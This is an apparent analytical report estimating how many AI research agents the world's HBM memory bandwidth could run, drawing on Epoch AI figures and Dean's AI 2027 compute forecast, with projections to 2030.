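Groq and Cerebras make chips that keep the whole model in SRAM. These chips are very fast but hold little data: 230 MB on Groq's first chip and 44 GB on Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3. Kimi's 500 GB of weights would fill about 2,200 Groq chips or 12 WSE-3s, before counting any cache. Both companies have sold inference on open models since 2024, often at hundreds of tokens a second per user, so the approach works, but its market share is small. Patel and Singh put GPUs at about 80% of accelerator revenue, and much of the rest goes to chips with HBM from Google and Amazon. SRAM chips also need logic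 wafers, which are scarce.

SanDisk and SK Hynix are developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. Each stack would hold many times as much data as an HBM stack. But flash is slow to begin each read and wears out when written often, so it would suit weights, which stay fixed during inference, better than caches. SanDisk planned to have its first samples in the second half of 2026, so the product has no track record yet.

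### Where the savings go

Developers tend to use memory savings to run larger models and longer contexts, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, up from 284 billion in V4-Flash. At half a byte each, the extra weights take up about 134 GB. The new model's smaller cache saves about 0.34 GB for each user with 128,000 tokens of context, so a copy of it needs less HBM than a copy of the old one only if it serves more than about 400 such users at once.

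Longer contexts also offset the savings. According to Li and colleagues, earlier DeepSeek models accepted up to 160,000 tokens. The V4 models accept a million, about six times as many. If users filled the context window, the larger V4 model's cache would be only about 40% smaller than an earlier model's, even though it needs a tenth of the memory per token.

Models can also write more. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 made it write about 2.5 times as many tokens and increased its DeepSWE score from 66% to 74%.

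This spending gives users better answers. But we can't estimate how many copies of the best model will run in 2030 by assuming that it will need as little memory as a compressed version of today's best model.

### What is left to gain

A forecast should also leave out savings that today's figures already include. DeepSeek's cache per token has shrunk 437-fold since its first model, but most of that reduction is already counted. The Kimi rack already uses mixture of experts, latent attention, 4-bit weights and prompt reuse, so counting their savings again would inflate the estimate many times over.

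The remaining gain depends on the workload. The table uses the average agent from the earlier calculation, with 128,000 tokens of context and 35 tokens a second, and applies Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware. It leaves out speculative decoding, which helps little in large batches.

| Change | What then limits the rack | Agents writing at once | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reading caches | About 850 | – |
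| 4-bit cache instead of 8-bit | Arithmetic | About 1,300 | 1.5 times |
| Attention like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's | Arithmetic | About 10,000 | About 12 times |

In the last row, cache reads almost disappear, and so does most of the arithmetic for attention. The work left is mainly passing tokens through the weights, plus an allowance of a quarter for the remaining attention. This is a theoretical ceiling for a model with Kimi's weights and DeepSeek's attention. Nobody has built such a model, so ten times is a more sensible upper limit. For short prompts, arithmetic already limits the rack, so smaller caches would add almost nothing.

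Some of the tenfold gain may already have been realized. DeepSeek serves its own models this way, and the leading American labs don't publish their cache sizes. A lab that already uses a similar attention method would gain an amount near the bottom of the range. A reasonable middle guess for the industry is a one-time gain of three or four times, spread over several years.

For the same model and context length, inference per gigabyte of HBM could therefore still rise to between 1.5 and 10 times today's level. If developers double both the weights that each token uses and the context length, the range falls to between about 0.75 and 5 times.

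## How many AI researchers could the HBM supply run?

The HBM in all the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 could keep roughly 100 million copies of a trillion-weight model writing at once, if the chips did nothing else. A single developer could run far fewer, because it has only some of the chips and needs most of those for experiments and customers. The number of human researchers those copies could replace is much less certain. Depending on the estimation method, one copy writing all day does the work of 0.4 to 13 people.

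The estimate takes three steps:

copies writing at once = memory bandwidth ÷ bandwidth per copy

tokens a day = copies × tokens a second per copy × 86,400

human researchers = tokens a day ÷ tokens that replace one human workday

### From bandwidth to running copies

Epoch AI applied its rack model to the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It assumed that all of them were in 72-GPU racks, about 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300, and that every rack served Kimi K2.6. It required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, a rough minimum for a reply to feel acceptable. Commercial services ran at 30 to 60 tokens a second in Epoch AI's spot checks. Dividing the total tokens per second by 35 gives the number of copies of the model that could write at the same time.

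| Input per request | Tokens/s, all Blackwell racks | Copies writing at once | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,000–12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 300 |

Capacity falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom because Epoch AI treats every request as a new prompt, so with long inputs a rack spends nearly all its time on prefill.

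The bottom row is too low for research agents because they reuse most of their context. At the rate of context reuse recorded in real coding sessions, a rack has enough bandwidth for about 850 copies to write at once, each with 128,000 tokens of context. GB200 and GB300 racks have the same bandwidth, so this figure applies to both. All 48,000 racks could then run about 41 million copies, which would write a total of 1.4 billion tokens a second.

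At 850 copies per 576 TB/s, each copy needs about 0.68 TB/s of advertised bandwidth. Less than a quarter of that goes to reading the copy's own cache, and the rest covers its share of reading the weights and the bandwidth that real systems lose. An H100 could therefore support about four copies and a Rubin GPU about 28, and the 70 million TB/s in all the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 could support about 100 million. The actual limit is lower, because older accelerators with little memory run such a large model badly.

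Since the recorded agents wrote only 41% of the time, a GB200 rack can run about 2,100 of them at once and still hold all their caches. A Rubin rack, by contrast, has enough bandwidth for about 5,000 such agents but room for the caches of only about 4,500. With eight-layer stacks, it would have room for about 3,000.

### From copies to people

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. It used reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of arithmetic speed in multiples of one H100. About 44% of these, or 480,000, were running models. Epoch AI assumed that they ran at 5% to 30% of their peak speed and that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. This gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

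An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the daily thinking of 80 million people. The second uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday of such tasks takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from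 400,000 to around 300 million.

The same conversions apply to one copy that writes 35 tokens a second without a break, or about 3 million tokens a day.

| Basis | Tokens per human workday | People replaced by one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 13 |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 4 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 0.4 |

This is the least certain step in the calculation. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 33, and neither accounts for tasks the model can't do at all. Epoch AI warns that the 7 million workers in its estimate can't fill 7 million jobs. Most of the tokens already go to OpenAI's customers, so they aren't spare capacity.

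Epoch AI counted arithmetic but not bandwidth, and notes that a better model would include both. At 3 TB/s each, 480,000 H100s have 1.4 million TB/s of bandwidth, enough for about 2.1 million copies with 128,000 tokens of context each. These would write 6.4 trillion tokens a day, a third of Epoch AI's figure, which would reduce its estimate of 7 million workers to about 2.4 million. Most ChatGPT conversations are much shorter than 128,000 tokens, so a difference of about this size is expected.

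Another method divides OpenAI's computing capacity by that of a human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations a second. This gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its numbers give a factor of 70. The brain's capacity is too uncertain for this method to give a reliable estimate.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the one direct comparison between research agents and human researchers. In 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended AI safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

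If the two people worked 80 hours in total, an hour of their work closed about 2.4 times as much of the gap as an hour of an agent's work. If the agents wrote as fast and as often as the recorded coding agents, they needed about 1 million tokens to match a human workday, which is near the low end of the METR range. But this was a single task, chosen by the company that sells the agents, and the agents could check their work against a score. The last part of a gap is also usually harder to close than the first, so the comparison may be unfair to the agents.

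Agents do best on work as well defined as that. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. There is no such score for choosing which question to work on, and token counts can't measure it either.

### The AI 2027 forecast

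In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) made a similar estimate for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. He measured the available chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed.

His model's 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB at half a byte each. It runs on a server that he expects the leading developer to design itself, with 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. After the weights and some reserve, 11 TB are left for caches, which is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Each step reads the weights and caches, 16 TB in total, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. At the other extreme, he spreads one model over ten servers to serve only ten users.

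| 1,000 servers | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens/s per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens/s in total | 20 million | 1.4 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore cuts total output by more than nine tenths. The Kimi rack could likewise run only about 85 copies with long contexts at 100 tokens a second, a tenth as many as at 35. Dean chose a point between his two extremes. He forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second for the start of 2027, and 600,000 copies of a smaller and better model at 430 tokens a second for the end of the year.

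The two estimates are easier to compare once both are expressed in tokens and converted in the same way.

| | Epoch AI, 2025 | Dean, early 2027 | Dean, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 480,000 H100e | 400,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Share of the developer's chips | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| What limits output | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
| Weights used per token | 50–300 billion | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
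| Context per copy | Not modelled | 20,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| Tokens/s in total | 220 million | 69 million | 260 million |
| Human workdays a day | 2.4–80 million | 0.7–25 million | 3–90 million |

The results are close partly because Dean's choices offset each other. He uses a far heavier model than Epoch AI, but his server has twice as much bandwidth as arithmetic, both measured relative to an H100. By his figures, a Rubin GPU has slightly less bandwidth than arithmetic on that scale, so a developer using Rubin GPUs would get less than half as many tokens from the same number of H100e.

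His assumption of 20,000 tokens of context is also low. In practice, coding agents use about 120,000, and at 128,000 a server would fit only about 70 copies instead of 440. Multiplying his figures for the cache gives 250 GB per copy, and a server would fit just 44 copies of that size, so he must have assumed a cache about ten times smaller than the one he describes. That is reasonable now that latent attention is common. Caches as small as those of DeepSeek's latest models would more than make up for the longer context.

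Dean's forecast for memory has held up well. He expected HBM production, adjusted for the growing difficulty of making it, to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, close to the factor of 1.7 estimated earlier for 2025 and 2026.

### What the developers run now

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. If those agents ran a model like Kimi with long contexts, they would need about 14 GB200 racks, or 1,000 GPUs, which is about 0.2% of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

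Anthropic's models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi's developer does for K2.6, and guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit. If so, a token from a leading model would cost nearly four times as much to produce as one from K2.6. At that cost, 30,000 agents would still take only about 1% of Anthropic's chips.

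Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from August. If these were nearly all the decisions they made, each of those agents acted about once every 80 seconds, which suggests that agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments, tests or people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median was $14 in late March, according to Tunguz's *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026), which reads the figure from OpenAI's chart. Across the whole research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, equivalent to about one agent per person running day and night.

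The number of output tokens $600 buys depends on how much context the agents reread. Epoch AI calculated that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 if an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, so $600 would buy about 10 million. But the recorded coding agents read several hundred tokens, most of them from the cache, for each one they wrote. At those ratios, $600 buys only 2 to 3 million output tokens if cached input costs a tenth as much as new input and output costs five times as much as new input. A single copy could write that many in a day, which fits OpenAI's figure of about one agent per person.

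Agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI still need people. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It does not work fully on its own in any of the areas Anthropic measured. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

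The developers could run many more agents than they do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five of them were using at the end of 2025. The last column applies Dean's 6% to each estimate and assumes a Kimi-sized model, long contexts and 3 TB/s per H100e.

| Developer | Chips in use, H100e | 90% interval | Copies writing at once on 6% of chips |
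|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 460,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 420,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 310,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 260,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 160,000 |

Epoch AI breaks these totals down by use only for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development, including training, and about half to serve its products. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI found earlier that most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Dean instead assumed that 40% of the chips in 2024 were used for training runs and 4% for experiments. The categories may not match exactly, but his figures for the early years probably understate how much computing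 power experiments need.

### Copies in 2030

The next table divides total HBM bandwidth in each of the three growth cases by 0.68 TB/s per copy. It assumes that a leading developer has 10% of the world's bandwidth and uses 6% of that to run AI researchers. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was about 7.5%, and Dean expected the leader to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027.

| | End of 2025 | Low, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | High, 2030 |
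|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bandwidth shipped, TB/s | 70 million | 1,100 million | 1,600 million | 2,900 million |
| Copies writing at once, whole world | 100 million | 1.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Copies writing at once, one developer | 0.6 million | 10 million | 14 million | 26 million |
| People replaced, at 8 million tokens a workday | 0.2 million | 4 million | 5 million | 10 million |
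| People replaced, at 240,000 tokens a workday | 8 million | 120 million | 180 million | 320 million |

HBM supply is one of the better-known parts of this calculation. The high case has 2.6 times as many copies as the low one, while the choice of conversion changes the result by a factor of 33. Epoch AI counted roughly 10,000 people working at the leading AI developers in 2025, and even the smallest number in the 2030 columns is several hundred times that.

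The table is based on a model of Kimi's size. If a leading model needed four times as much bandwidth per token, every row after the first would fall to a quarter of its value. The middle guess for the gain from smaller caches and other software was three to four times, which would roughly offset that. If the best models keep growing until 2030, there will be fewer copies, though each will presumably do better work.

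### Experiments, overlapping work and customers

AI researchers have to test their ideas for improving models, and the tests run on the same accelerators as the researchers themselves. Dean therefore kept the share of chips that run AI researchers at 6% and gave experiments 35% by late 2027. With more AI researchers, his fictional developer would have had too few chips for their experiments.

As a rough estimate, if Anthropic used half its chips for research and development at the end of 2025, as OpenAI did, it had about 600,000 H100e for this work, or 20 for each of the 30,000 agents it was running by August. In the middle case for 2030, the leading developer's research half would have the bandwidth of about 27 million H100s. Its 14 million copies writing at once correspond to about 34 million agents at work, so each agent would have less than one H100 for its experiments. To keep 20 per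 agent, the developer could run only about 1.3 million agents.

On these assumptions, running the agents takes only a small part of the HBM needed to keep them usefully busy. The ratio of 20 will probably fall, since developers are adding agents faster than chips. Agents can also do a lot of useful work, such as fixing infrastructure, without large experiments. OpenAI reports that its researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often than before.

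OpenAI's experience suggests that its researchers want to run more experiments than its chips allow. It calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. When it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power used to train them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, making up about 85% of the drop.

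Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas, and some research has to happen in sequence. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the value of a million copies. If, for illustration, useful work grew with the square root of the number of copies, 1.3 million agents would do as much as about 1,100 whose work did not overlap. Running fewer, faster copies would waste less effort but use HBM much less efficiently. Dean expected developers to shift towards speed after 2027 as additional copies became less useful.

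Evidence from inside AI developers suggests that agents help a good deal, but much less than the number of agents would imply. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled if the code is as good as before, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Overall progress also increases by less than output per researcher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to run about five times as fast for AI progress to double, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times.

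METR then reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI labour probably caused most of the speedup. METR found no obstacle that would stop further acceleration, which counts against the two objections above. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the published report, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked closely at the supply of chips for experiments.

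AI researchers would compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or as much as some Apple engineers are allowed to. All the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 could generate about 3.6 billion a second for agents with long contexts, so demand at the top of that range would leave no chips for research. Anthropic has already cut customers' usage limits at peak hours to manage demand.

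A developer that runs an agent for its own research gives up the revenue it could earn from the same chips. If all 10,000 people at the leading developers each used $600 of inference a day, the total would be $2.2 billion a year at customer prices. At $7,000 a day each, it would be about $26 billion, half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power in 2026.
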